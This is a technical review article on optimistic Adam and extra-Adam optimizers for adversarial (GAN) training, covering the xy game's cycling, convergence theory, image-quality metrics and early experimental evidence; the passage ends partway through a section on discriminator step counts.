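# Optimistic and extragradient optimizers in deep adversarial training: the empirical record

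## Training two networks against each other, and why they can circle

Optimistic Adam and extra-Adam are optimizers, rules for adjusting a neural network's weights during training. Both modify Adam, the standard optimizer of deep learning, for the case in which two networks train against each other and each one's progress changes the other's task. *Training GANs with Optimism* (Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) proposed optimistic Adam, and *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) proposed extra-Adam. Both groups worked on generative adversarial networks (GANs), a method for producing artificial images and other data. They wanted to stop the two networks from circling a solution indefinitely without settling on it, which can happen under ordinary gradient training. The same could happen wherever developers train AI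 systems in opposition, such as two debaters, or a prover and a verifier that checks its arguments.

### The game and its losses

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced GANs with a comparison to counterfeiters and police. A generator network G turns random noise z into a sample G(z), such as an image. A discriminator network D receives either a real image or a generated one and outputs the probability that it is real. Training makes D more accurate and, at the same time, adjusts G so that D makes mistakes:

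$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

If the networks have unlimited capacity, this game has a single solution, in which G reproduces the data distribution and D outputs one half everywhere. This solution is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can lower its own loss by changing only its own weights. For real networks, an equilibrium may not exist. *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (2020) gives examples of GAN problems that have none, and its experiments with three standard implementations suggest that the trained networks are not at a local equilibrium.

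Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, replaced the probability with an unrestricted score. Suppose the real data lie on a vertical line and the generated data on a parallel line at distance d. The measure of difference behind the original loss, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, has the same value for every d except zero, so the generator has no slope to follow. The Wasserstein distance, which is the least cost of carrying the mass of one distribution over to the other, is simply d. The Wasserstein GAN (WGAN) estimates this distance with a discriminator whose score may differ between two images by no more than the distance between them, a limit that mathematicians write as a Lipschitz norm of at most 1:

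$$\min_G \max_{\|D\|_L \le 1} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{z}[D(G(z))]$$

To keep the slope limited, Arjovsky and colleagues clipped every discriminator weight to a small interval after each update. They admitted that this was "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint". Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, added a gradient penalty to the discriminator's loss instead, and the result goes by the name WGAN-GP:

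$$L_D = \mathbb{E}_{z}[D(G(z))] - \mathbb{E}_{x}[D(x)] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\hat x}\big[(\|\nabla_{\hat x} D(\hat x)\|_2 - 1)^2\big]$$

Here $\hat x$ is a random point on the straight line between a real image and a generated one, and λ is 10. The penalty made training much less fragile. When Gulrajani and colleagues drew 200 network designs at random and trained each with both losses, 147 passed a middling quality threshold only with WGAN-GP, 42 passed with either loss, 11 with neither, and none with the original loss alone. They say they chose the pool of designs to show a regime where their method succeeds. The related R1 penalty drives the slope towards zero and applies only at real images. The reason, according to *Image Generation Models* (2026), is that a generator that already matches the data should receive no further push.

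The original game and the plain WGAN are zero-sum, meaning that the two players' losses sum to zero. Common GAN losses are not exactly zero-sum. Goodfellow and colleagues advised training the generator to maximise log D(G(z)), because the term in the original formula goes flat early in training, when D confidently rejects every fake. This change keeps the same stationary points, but the losses no longer sum to zero. In WGAN-GP, as Gidel and colleagues point out, the penalty enters only the discriminator's loss but depends on the generator through the points $\hat x$. Theorems about zero-sum games therefore do not strictly apply to the losses that practitioners prefer, and most of those theorems also need convexity conditions that neural networks may not satisfy.

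### Order of play, and Adam

Under simultaneous updates, both networks compute their gradients at the current weights and then step together. Under alternating updates, one network steps first and the other computes its gradient against the new weights. GAN code mostly alternates, and often gives the discriminator several steps for each generator step. Goodfellow and colleagues used one discriminator step because it required the least computation. Arjovsky and colleagues used five, because the gradient that reaches a WGAN's generator becomes more reliable as the discriminator approaches its optimum, whereas a near-perfect discriminator in the original GAN leaves the generator almost no gradient. WGAN-GP also used five. With five discriminator steps, each generator update takes six gradient evaluations instead of two, where one evaluation means computing one network's gradient on one batch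 of data.

Using a separate learning rate for each network can keep the discriminator ahead with less computation. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) did this in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, updating each network once per iteration. On WGAN-GP image models, they set the discriminator's learning rate to three times the generator's.

Almost all of this work runs on Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, designed for minimising a single noisy loss. Let $g_t$ be the gradient at step t. Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of its square, corrects both for having started at zero, and moves each weight by their ratio:

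$$m_t=\beta_1 m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t=\beta_2 v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

$$\hat m_t=\frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t=\frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}, \qquad \theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

Adam's defaults are α = 0.001, beta1 = 0.9, beta2 = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. Beta1 controls momentum. At 0.9, Adam averages roughly the last ten gradients, and at 0 it uses only the current one. Beta2 does the same for the squared gradients, averaging over roughly a thousand steps at its default. Dividing by the square root of this second average cancels the scale of the gradient, so α alone roughly caps how far a weight can move in one step.

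In a game, the older gradients in that average were computed when the opponent had different weights. Arjovsky and colleagues found that WGAN training sometimes became unstable when the discriminator used Adam with beta1 above zero, and that during these episodes Adam's step usually pointed against the current gradient. They switched to RMSProp, a predecessor of Adam, which they ran without momentum. Gulrajani and colleagues went back to Adam with beta1 = 0 and beta2 = 0.9, and Gidel and colleagues settled on 0.5 and 0.9. A comparison with "Adam" therefore means little without knowing beta1, since several GAN groups had already abandoned the default of 0.9.

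### Scoring the images

In most GANs neither player's loss tracks image quality, since each loss depends on how strong the opponent happens to be. Researchers score the generated images separately, with the help of Inception, a network trained to sort photographs into the categories of the ImageNet collection. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, proposed the Inception score (IS):

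$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{KL}(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y))\big)$$

where p(y|x) is the distribution of labels that Inception assigns to one generated image, p(y) is the average of these over all of them, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first departs from the second. The score is high when each image gets a confident label and the labels vary from image to image. It needs many samples, about 50,000, because part of it measures variety. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Gulrajani and colleagues listed 6.16 for DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, and 7.86 for their own best model trained without labels.

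The main weakness of IS is that its formula doesn't use any real images. A generator that had memorised one sharp, easily classified picture per category would get the maximum score. The score also depends on ImageNet's categories. *Reducing Noise in GAN Training with Variance Reduced Extragradient* (2019) notes that IS is low on SVHN, a set of photographed digits, because ImageNet has hardly any numerals.

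Heusel and colleagues proposed the Fréchet inception distance (FID) as a remedy. They ran real and generated images through Inception, recorded the activity of a late layer, and treated each set of activations as a Gaussian cloud with a mean m and a covariance C. FID is the distance between the two clouds, with w marking the real images:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|m-m_w\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(C+C_w-2(C\,C_w)^{1/2}\big)$$

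A lower FID is better. When they damaged face photographs step by step with noise, blur, black rectangles and other distortions, FID rose steadily with the damage, while IS fluctuated, stayed flat or moved in the wrong direction. For scale, their method of giving each network its own learning rate lowered the best FID of WGAN-GP on CIFAR-10 from 29.3 to 24.8 in similar training time. But FID is zero for any two sets of images with equal means and covariances, however else they differ, and a single number cannot distinguish blurry images from repetitive ones. FID also depends on the number of samples, which varies between research groups, so values from different papers are hard to compare.

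### Circling in the simplest game

Let one player choose a number x to minimise the product xy, while the other chooses y to maximise it. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. With step size η, simultaneous gradient steps are

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta y_t, \qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta x_t$$

Squaring and adding makes the cross terms cancel:

$$x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2=(1+\eta^2)(x_t^2+y_t^2)$$

Each step is perpendicular to the line from the players' position to the equilibrium, so it follows the tangent of a circle around the equilibrium and ends outside that circle. At η = 0.1, the squared distance from equilibrium grows by a factor of 1.01 per step, which is barely visible over ten steps but comes to a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't stop it. With a step size of 0.01, 10,000 steps circle the equilibrium about as many times and still multiply the squared distance by about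 2.7. The path is a closed circle, the "stable orbit" that Salimans and colleagues described, only in the limit of infinitely small steps.

When the players alternate, so that y responds to the new x, the quantity $x^2+y^2-\eta xy$ never changes. The players therefore stay on a fixed ellipse around the equilibrium instead of spiralling outward, but they never reach it. Starting from x = 1, y = 0 with η = 0.1, they go round about once every 63 steps, and their squared distance from equilibrium stays between 0.95 and 1.05. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, proved that alternating play produces this kind of bounded cycling more generally in adversarial settings. Since GAN code mostly alternates, the explosive spiral in many theory papers overstates the danger to an ordinary training run, which is better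 compared to a bounded orbit.

The xy game also arises in a simple GAN. Daskalakis and colleagues trained a WGAN with a linear discriminator and a generator that learns only the mean of a normal distribution. Its loss reduces to that of the xy game with the equilibrium shifted. Plain gradient training cycled, and adding a gradient penalty, momentum or extra discriminator steps narrowed the range of the cycling but did not stop it.

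The xy game, however, is pure rotation, with no curvature to pull either player towards zero. Adding $\tfrac{c}{2}x^2-\tfrac{c}{2}y^2$ to the product gives each player a small penalty for moving away from zero, and the growth factor under simultaneous steps becomes $(1-\eta c)^2+\eta^2$. At η = 0.1, c = 0.06 is enough to bring this factor below 1, so plain gradient steps converge. How relevant the toy game is to large networks depends on how much of this inward pull their losses supply, which has to be measured.

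### Averages and the last iterate

A player on an orbit is never at the centre, but the average of its positions is close to it. Uniform averaging keeps the mean of all weights so far, while an exponential moving average (EMA) lets old weights fade:

$$\bar\theta_t=\tfrac{t-1}{t}\,\bar\theta_{t-1}+\tfrac{1}{t}\,\theta_t, \qquad\qquad \bar\theta_t=\beta\,\bar\theta_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,\theta_t$$

In the xy game with alternating steps, the uniform average's distance from equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1/(ηt); in the example it is about 0.02 or less after 1,000 steps. With simultaneous steps, the average diverges along with the players. Yazıcı, Foo and colleagues (2018) showed in *The Unusual Effectiveness of Averaging in GAN Training* that an EMA shrinks the orbit without removing it. With β = 0.999 at every step, an orbit of 63 steps shrinks to about a hundredth of its radius. They still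 preferred the EMA in real GANs, because the weights drift during training and a uniform average mixes late networks with much earlier and worse ones. Either average adds little overhead and does not affect training.

Theorists nonetheless wanted the last iterate, the weights at the end of training, to converge without averaging. The classical guarantee covers games in which each player's loss is convex in its own weights. In these games, the average of the weights over T gradient steps comes within an error of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ of equilibrium, but nothing comparable holds for the last iterate, and a large family of standard methods provably keeps cycling. Neural networks are not convex, so even the guarantee for the average does not apply to them. For that reason, Daskalakis and colleagues called averaging the weights of neural networks "prohibitive" and argued that the training rule itself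 had to bring the last iterate close to equilibrium. A more obvious problem is that swapping two hidden units in a network leaves its function unchanged, yet the average of the two versions may compute a different function. Both objections are sound in theory, but Yazıcı and colleagues found that averaging still improved image scores across several datasets and losses. Experimenters also often report the best score reached at any point in a run rather than the score of the last iterate. In the xy game, at least, the last iterate of optimistic and extragradient methods does spiral in to zero when the step size is suitably small.

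## How optimistic Adam and extra-Adam compute a step

Optimistic Adam and extra-Adam each combine Adam with an older method for solving games. The older methods use plain gradients, and the xy game is small enough that their steps can be computed by hand.

### The extragradient step

Korpelevich published the extragradient method in 1976. Both players take an ordinary gradient step to a trial point and compute their gradients there. They then return to where they started and apply the gradients from the trial point. Let ω stand for the weights of both players together and F(ω) for their gradients, each taken on that player's own loss. With step size η,

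$$\omega'_t=\omega_t-\eta F(\omega_t), \qquad \omega_{t+1}=\omega_t-\eta F(\omega'_t)$$

In the xy game F(x, y) = (y, −x), with a minus sign because the second player maximises. Take η = 0.1 and start from x = 1, y = 0. The trial step leads to (1, 0.1). The gradient for x at that point is 0.1, so x moves from 1 to 0.99, whereas an ordinary simultaneous step would have left it at 1. The first three steps are:

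| Step | Start | Trial point | End | Squared distance at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0.1) | (0.99, 0.1) | 0.9901 |
| 2 | (0.99, 0.1) | (0.98, 0.199) | (0.9701, 0.198) | 0.9803 |
| 3 | (0.9701, 0.198) | (0.9503, 0.2950) | (0.9406, 0.2930) | 0.9706 |

Every step multiplies the squared distance by the same factor, which Gidel and colleagues derive:

$$x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2=(1-\eta^2+\eta^4)(x_t^2+y_t^2)$$

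At η = 0.1 the factor is 0.9901. The players still circle the equilibrium about once every 62 steps, but each lap brings them about 27% closer, and after 1,000 steps they are about 0.007 away. Smaller steps weaken the inward pull. At η = 0.01 the factor is 0.9999, and 10,000 steps reduce the distance by only about 40%.

Gidel and colleagues explain the improvement by comparison with an implicit step, which uses the gradient at the point where the step will end:

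$$\omega_{t+1}=\omega_t-\eta F(\omega_{t+1})$$

On the xy game, the implicit step divides the squared distance to the equilibrium by 1 + η², so it converges for any step size. At η = 0.1, this multiplies the squared distance by 0.990099, almost exactly as the extragradient step does. An implicit step is impractical for a neural network because the new weights appear on both sides of the update, so each step requires solving a large nonlinear system. The trial point is an easily computed estimate of where the step will end, and it is accurate enough for convergence on the xy game when η is below 1. Optimization theorists call the implicit step the proximal point method. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (2026) credits Mokhtari and colleagues with showing in 2020 that both the extragradient and optimistic steps approximate it.

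### Reusing the previous gradient

An extragradient step costs two gradients per player, and the first serves only to find the trial point. Gidel and colleagues replaced it with the gradient saved from the previous trial point and called the result extrapolation from the past:

$$\omega'_t=\omega_t-\eta F(\omega'_{t-1}), \qquad \omega_{t+1}=\omega_t-\eta F(\omega'_t)$$

The idea was not new. Dou and Li (2021), in *On the One-sided Convergence of Adam-type Algorithms*, trace it to a 1980 paper by Popov. It is also the optimistic step of Daskalakis and colleagues in another notation. The second equation gives the next starting point, and the first then gives the next trial point, ω′ₜ₊₁ = ωₜ − 2ηF(ω′ₜ). Substituting ωₜ = ω′ₜ + ηF(ω′ₜ₋₁) leaves only trial points:

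$$\omega'_{t+1}=\omega'_t-2\eta F(\omega'_t)+\eta F(\omega'_{t-1})$$

The optimistic step uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one. The weights that an optimistic method outputs are the trial points of extrapolation from the past. The two methods are no longer equivalent if the weights must stay within a fixed range, as they do under weight clipping.

The term 2gₜ − gₜ₋₁ equals gₜ + (gₜ − gₜ₋₁), the current gradient plus its latest change, which is a straight-line forecast of the next gradient. Daskalakis and colleagues derive the formula from online learning, where a player can add a prediction of its next gradient to each step if it subtracts its previous prediction. Using the last gradient as the prediction gives the optimistic step. They also tried running averages of past gradients as predictions. The forecast is good only if the opponent moves little between steps, so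 they expected optimism to work best with one discriminator step per generator step, since five discriminator steps make the generator's next gradient much harder to predict.

Ordinary momentum adds past gradients, whereas the optimistic step subtracts one. Gidel and colleagues point out that even Nesterov's momentum, which also looks ahead, does not converge on the xy game.

From (1, 0), with an ordinary first step because no earlier gradient exists, the optimistic method goes to (1, 0.1), (0.98, 0.2), (0.95, 0.296) and (0.9108, 0.388). The squared distances are 1.01, 1.0004, 0.9901 and 0.9801. The players begin by moving outward, and then the factor per step settles at

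$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+\sqrt{1-4\eta^2}\right)\approx 0.9899$$

The optimistic step is marginally better than the extragradient step and uses half as many gradients, but its range of usable step sizes is narrower. On the xy game, it converges only for η below about 0.58.

### Adding Adam

Optimistic Adam computes Adam's full step, including the averaging and the division, and then applies the optimistic formula to it. The pseudocode below follows Daskalakis and colleagues. In it, m, v and the hats mean the same as in Adam, and each network runs its own copy of the optimizer.

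```
Optimistic Adam: one step for one network
  g      <- gradient at θ, on a new batch
  m      <- β1·m + (1 − β1)·g
  v      <- β2·v + (1 − β2)·g²
  u      <- m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)
  θ      <- θ − 2α·u + α·u_previous
  u_previous <- u
```

Extra-Adam takes two Adam steps from the same starting weights, one to reach the trial point and one to make the real move. Gidel and colleagues give two options for the algorithm, the second of which is the Adam version of extrapolation from the past.

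```
Extra-Adam: one step for one network
  Option 1 (extrapolation):
      g  <- gradient at θ, on a new batch
  Option 2 (extrapolation from the past):
      g  <- g_trial, saved from the previous step
  m, v   <- averages updated with g
  θ_trial <- θ − α·m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

  (wait until both networks are at their trial weights)

  g_trial <- gradient at θ_trial, on a new batch
  m, v   <- the same averages, updated again with g_trial
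  θ      <- θ − α·m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)
```

With plain gradients, the optimistic step and extrapolation from the past are the same algorithm. They differ with Adam because the averages update at different moments. Optimistic Adam updates m and v once per step, while Extra-Adam updates a single shared pair twice, so older gradients fade from its averages twice as fast per step. Under option 2 (extrapolation from the past), every gradient also enters the averages twice, first when it is new and again one step later as the saved gradient.

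Mertikopoulos, Lecouat and colleagues (2018), in *Optimistic Mirror Descent in Saddle-Point Problems*, kept one pair of averages for the trial step and a separate pair for the real step because this worked better in their experiments. They call the algorithm "optimistic Adam" in their pseudocode, but it computes two gradients per step and is an extragradient method. Results for "optimistic Adam" in different papers may therefore come from different algorithms.

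*Towards Better Understanding of Adaptive Gradient Algorithms in Generative Adversarial Nets* (Liu, Mroueh and colleagues, 2019) presents a simpler method, Optimistic Adagrad. It uses extrapolation from the past, but divides each weight's step by the square root of the sum of all that weight's past squared gradients, as in Adagrad, a forerunner of Adam. Since this sum never shrinks, the steps get smaller over time. The method has no momentum. Liu and colleagues note that optimistic Adam reduces to Optimistic Adagrad, with a declining learning rate, when beta1 is 0 and beta2 approaches 1.

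Implementations also differ between software packages. In Optax, an optimization library for JAX, optimistic Adam defaults to beta1 = 0.9 with Nesterov momentum, and users can set the size of the optimistic correction separately. The Optax documentation includes a run on the xy game in which the distance from equilibrium falls from 2.243 to 0.001 in about a thousand steps. In that run, the coefficient on the correction is 100 times the one on the ordinary Adam step, whereas the two are equal in the published algorithm. Flux's *OAdam*, for the Julia language, keeps the settings of the original image experiments, beta1 = 0.5 and beta2 = 0.9.

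### Gradient evaluations and memory

The table shows how many gradient evaluations each optimizer uses to update both networks once, and how many numbers it stores for each weight besides the weight and its current gradient.

| Optimizer | Gradient evaluations | Stored per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, one discriminator step | 2 | 2 (m, v) |
| Adam, five discriminator steps | 6 | 2 |
| Optimistic Adam | 2 | 3 (m, v, previous step) |
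| Extra-Adam, option 1 | 4 | 3 (m, v, copy of the weight) |
| Extra-Adam, option 2 | 2 | 4 (m, v, copy of the weight, saved gradient) |
| Two-pair version of Mertikopoulos and colleagues | 4 | 5 (two of m, two of v, copy of the weight) |
| Optimistic Adagrad | 2 | 3 (sum of squares, saved gradient, second set of weights) |

Actual code may need slightly more or less memory. Berard, one of the inventors of extra-Adam, implemented optimistic Adam in *omd.py*. This code stores the previous average and the previous denominator separately, for a total of four numbers per weight. Cooper, a PyTorch library that includes Berard's extra-Adam code with minor edits, copies the weights before the trial step and deletes the copy after the real step, so the third number takes up memory for only part of each step. For a network with 100 million weights at four bytes per number, each extra number per weight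 takes 0.4 gigabytes.

The extra memory is therefore modest, and the number of gradients matters more. Standard extra-Adam computes twice as many gradients per update as Adam with one discriminator step, but only two thirds as many as Adam with five.

### What the theorems cover

Most of the convergence theorems concern plain gradient steps, and they assume games far simpler than a GAN. A game is bilinear if its loss is linear in each player's weights while the other player's stay fixed, which gives the general form

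$$x^\top A y+b^\top x+c^\top y+d$$

The xy game is the smallest example. A game is monotone if, for every two settings ω and ω′ of the weights,

$$\big(F(\omega)-F(\omega')\big)^\top(\omega-\omega')\ge 0$$

A zero-sum game is monotone when its loss is convex in the weights of the player who minimises it and concave in the weights of the player who maximises it. It is strongly monotone if the left-hand side is at least μ‖ω − ω′‖² for some positive μ, which guarantees an inward pull. In the xy game the left-hand side is always zero, so the game is monotone but not strongly monotone. GANs made of neural networks are in general not monotone.

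Daskalakis and colleagues proved that, on bilinear games with exact gradients and a small fixed step size η, the last iterate of the optimistic step ends up within a distance of order √η from the set of equilibria. Gidel and colleagues proved that extrapolation from the past converges geometrically, also with exact gradients, if the game is strongly monotone. For noisy gradients they needed only monotonicity, but their guarantee applies to the average of the trial points, not to the last iterate. It also assumes that the weights stay in a bounded region, and at a fixed step size it leaves an error proportional to the noise. The boundedness assumption matters because, as Mishchenko, Kovalev and colleagues (2019) point out in *Revisiting Stochastic Extragradient*, the existing noisy version of the extragradient method diverges on a simple bilinear problem if the weights are unbounded. They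 propose sampling the data differently to fix this.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues went beyond monotone games to what they call coherent ones. In a coherent game the equilibria are exactly the points ω* for which

$$F(\omega)^\top(\omega-\omega^*)\ge 0 \quad\text{for all } \omega$$

so that from no position does a gradient step head away from an equilibrium. They proved that the last iterate of the extragradient method converges in every such game, given exact gradients and suitable step sizes. With noisy gradients they had to assume that the inequality is strict everywhere except at equilibria. The xy game fails that assumption, so the theorem for noisy training leaves out the very example that motivated the method.

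None of these results covers Adam's division by √v. A proof could handle fixed denominators by measuring distance in rescaled units, but Adam's denominators rise and fall throughout training, so the units would keep changing. Adam can fail to converge even on convex problems with a single player. Gidel and colleagues say their interest in extra-Adam is practical and write that "we do not provide any convergence proof".

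Later proofs cover related optimizers whose denominators never decrease. Liu and colleagues proved that optimistic Adagrad reaches points where the gradients are small on average. They assumed that gradients and weights are bounded and that at least one point ω* satisfies the inequality above, which is known as the Minty condition. Dou and Li proved a similar result for an extragradient version of AMSGrad, a variant of Adam that never lets v decrease. They also found that the Minty condition did not hold for GANs during training. A weaker, one-sided condition did hold, and under it they proved that a modified algorithm converges for one player only.

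Theoretical work has continued, but it has mostly treated games and Adam separately. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* surveys results on optimistic and extragradient methods without Adam's rescaling. *Understanding Dynamics of Adam in Zero-Sum Games* (2026) analyses ordinary Adam and finds that its parameters can act differently in games than in minimisation. For example, a large ε, the constant Adam adds to its denominator, can improve convergence near an equilibrium. Neither line of work yet gives a guarantee for optimistic Adam or extra-Adam on a neural-network GAN with the settings used in practice, so the case for them must rest on experiments.

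### Optimistic Adam at beta1 = 0.5

The published pseudocode has a consequence that affects how to read those experiments. Suppose for the moment that Adam's denominator stays constant, so that an optimistic Adam step is proportional to 2mₜ − mₜ₋₁. Substituting Adam's rule for mₜ gives

$$2m_t-m_{t-1}=2(1-\beta_1)\,g_t+(2\beta_1-1)\,m_{t-1}$$

At beta1 = 0, this is the true optimistic step, 2gₜ − gₜ₋₁. At beta1 = 0.5, optimism and momentum cancel, so the second term vanishes and the right-hand side is gₜ, as in Adam with beta1 = 0. At beta1 = 0.9, the second term is positive and the rule is a form of momentum, with a weight of 0.2 on the newest gradient where Adam would give it 0.1.

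Daskalakis and colleagues used beta1 = 0.5 in their image experiments, both for optimistic Adam and for the ordinary Adam they compared it with. They may therefore have been comparing something close to Adam without momentum with Adam with momentum. Several GAN groups had already found momentum harmful, so a gain from removing it would not be surprising and would provide little evidence about the effect of optimism.

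Extra-Adam does not reduce to Adam in this way. At beta1 = 0.5 and with constant denominators, its real step under option 1 weights the gradient at the trial point by 0.5 and the gradient at the starting point by 0.25, with the rest of the weight on older gradients. Under option 2, the move from one trial point to the next is 1.25 times the newest gradient, minus 0.19 times the one before it and smaller multiples of earlier ones. This move is still optimistic, but much less so than in the plain method, where the weights are 2 and −1.

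The table shows how much this matters in the xy game. It gives the factor by which each update eventually multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium, assuming simultaneous updates, an effective step size of 0.1 and constant denominators.

| Optimizer | beta1 = 0 | beta1 = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1.010 | 1.028 |
| Optimistic Adam | 0.990 | 1.010 |
| Extra-Adam, either option | 0.990 | 1.003 |

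At beta1 = 0, optimistic Adam and extra-Adam both spiral inward. At 0.5, which Gidel and colleagues also used, both spiral outward, though more slowly than Adam. For small steps, optimistic Adam needs a beta1 below 1/3 to converge here, and extra-Adam under option 1 needs one below about 0.41. With alternating updates, optimistic Adam converges for any beta1 below 0.5, and at 0.5 it stays on the same closed orbit as plain gradient steps. A real GAN may have enough inward pull of its own to converge anyway. But the proof that optimism stops the circling in bilinear games does not carry over to optimistic Adam at the setting its inventors used.

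All of this depends on the denominators changing slowly, and at the original setting of beta2 = 0.9 they may not. Leaving aside ε and the start-up corrections, the exact step at beta1 = 0.5, multiplied by √vₜ, is

$$g_t+(1-\rho_t)\,m_{t-1}, \qquad \rho_t=\sqrt{\frac{v_t}{v_{t-1}}}=\sqrt{\beta_2+(1-\beta_2)\frac{g_t^2}{v_{t-1}}}$$

With Adam's default beta2 of 0.999, a gradient three times its usual size makes ρ about 1.004, and the leftover momentum is negligible. With beta2 = 0.9, the same gradient makes ρ about 1.34, so the step subtracts roughly a third of the old average. A gradient twice the usual size subtracts 14% of it, and a gradient of zero adds 5%. These amounts are small next to a typical gradient, but the optimistic correction can be small too. In the xy game with a step size of 0.1, consecutive gradients differ by only about 10%. The algebra alone therefore does not prove that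 optimistic Adam at these settings behaves like Adam without momentum over hundreds of thousands of updates.

An experiment could test whether optimistic Adam's advantage over Adam at beta1 = 0.5 comes from the loss of momentum. It would train the same GAN with ordinary Adam at beta1 = 0 and with optimistic Adam at beta1 = 0.5, keeping beta2 at 0.9, using one discriminator step per generator step, and tuning both learning rates equally thoroughly. If the two did equally well, the loss of momentum would explain the advantage. Adding optimistic Adam at beta1 = 0 would test optimism at full strength. Mertikopoulos and colleagues came closer to this experiment than the other two groups. In their image experiments, they set beta1 to 0 for both Adam and their extragradient version, so momentum cannot explain the difference they found, although their version computed twice as many gradients per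 update.

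## The case that these optimizers train better image generators

The theorems do not cover real networks, so supporters of optimistic and extragradient methods had to rely on experiments. Four groups ran them between 2017 and 2019, and all four reported better generators than the standard optimizers produced. They tested the methods first on simple problems with known answers, then on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and in one case on ImageNet.

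### Problems with a known answer

Inception scores are an indirect measure of a generator, so Daskalakis and colleagues started with distributions that they could write down. In the game where a generator learns the mean of a normal distribution, the optimistic step still converged when it used noisy gradients from batches of 50 or 200 samples, though they warn that the batch has to be of decent size. They then made the generator learn a covariance matrix, which describes how the coordinates of the data vary together, against a discriminator that was a quadratic function. This game is no longer bilinear. In one dimension, with true standard deviation σ, generator weight V and discriminator weight W, the loss is

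$$L(V,W)=W(\sigma^2-V^2)$$

In both two and three dimensions, gradient descent cycled while the optimistic step converged. The result may have carried over because the game, though nonlinear overall, is approximately bilinear near its equilibrium. If V = σ + v for a small v, the loss is approximately −2σWv, which is the xy game with a different scale.

The first test with neural networks used short DNA sequences. Sequences that have the same function in the genome, such as binding a particular protein, are similar but not identical. Biologists describe such a family with a position weight matrix, a table of the probability of each of the four letters at each position. Daskalakis and colleagues drew 40,000 six-letter sequences from one matrix, set aside a tenth for validation, and trained small convolutional WGANs to imitate the rest.

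Only 4,096 six-letter sequences exist. The matrix gives the exact probability q(s) of each, and counting the generator's output gives its frequency p(s). The KL divergence, which also appears in the Inception score, compares the two:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_s p(s)\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

The divergence is zero only if the generator has the distribution exactly right. Suppose the true probability of the letter A at some position is 70%, and that of each of the other three letters is 10%. A generator that used all four equally often at that position would add 0.43 to the divergence, if it generated the positions independently of one another.

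The experimenters compared gradient descent, two kinds of momentum, and Adagrad with three versions of the optimistic step. These versions predicted the next gradient from the last one, from the average of all past ones, or from an average that discounts older ones. The experimenters tried both one and five discriminator steps per generator step. For every optimizer and learning rate, they trained 50 models from scratch, then compared the full distribution of KL values and ranked the methods by their medians.

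They also chose the best model in two ways. First, they picked the learning rate and the point in training that gave the lowest discriminator loss on the validation sequences, because in a WGAN that loss tends to track sample quality. By this rule, optimistic gradient steps reached a lower KL divergence than the ordinary gradient methods. Second, they used the networks as they stood after the last pass through the training data, which correspond to the last iterate in the theory. By this rule, optimistic Adam performed best. Under both rules, the optimistic method did better with one discriminator step than with five.

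This experiment measures success more directly than any other in the four studies, and with 50 repetitions, the result is unlikely to be due to chance. But the networks were tiny. The discriminator had one convolutional layer and one hidden layer of 32 units, so the result is better evidence about small games than about image models.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues trained generators on points in the plane, where failure is easy to see. The points came from 16 Gaussian clusters on a four-by-four grid, and the generator and discriminator each had six layers of 384 units. A generator can fail on this problem by covering only a few clusters (mode collapse) or by hopping from one group of clusters to another as the discriminator catches up with it. They trained with Adam and RMSProp, with and without an extragradient step, and chose learning rates by grid search. Over 20,000 iterations, the plain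 versions of both optimizers collapsed or oscillated, while the versions with the extra step learned the grid of clusters and oscillated much less. Hopping between clusters is probably the closest thing in a neural network to the circling in the xy game.

### One discriminator step instead of five

The DNA result suggested that WGANs trained with optimism might need only one discriminator step per generator update instead of the usual five, which would save most of the discriminator's computation.

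Extra discriminator steps and optimism both deal with an opponent that changes during training. Taking several discriminator steps in a row brings the discriminator close to its best response, so the generator's problem is closer to ordinary minimisation. In the game of learning a mean, Daskalakis and colleagues found that this shrank the cycles more than any other standard remedy they tried. Optimism lets the opponent keep changing and relies on the next gradient being predictable.

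In the xy game, a straight-line forecast of x's gradient becomes less accurate when the second player takes several steps for each update of x. The gradient for x is y, so if the second player takes k steps of size η while x stands still, that gradient changes by kηx, k times as much as with a single step. The forecast assumes that the next change will equal the last one. Its error is the difference between the two changes, which also grows by a factor of k. In a neural network, the five steps use five different batches and follow a curved loss, so the forecast should be even less accurate.

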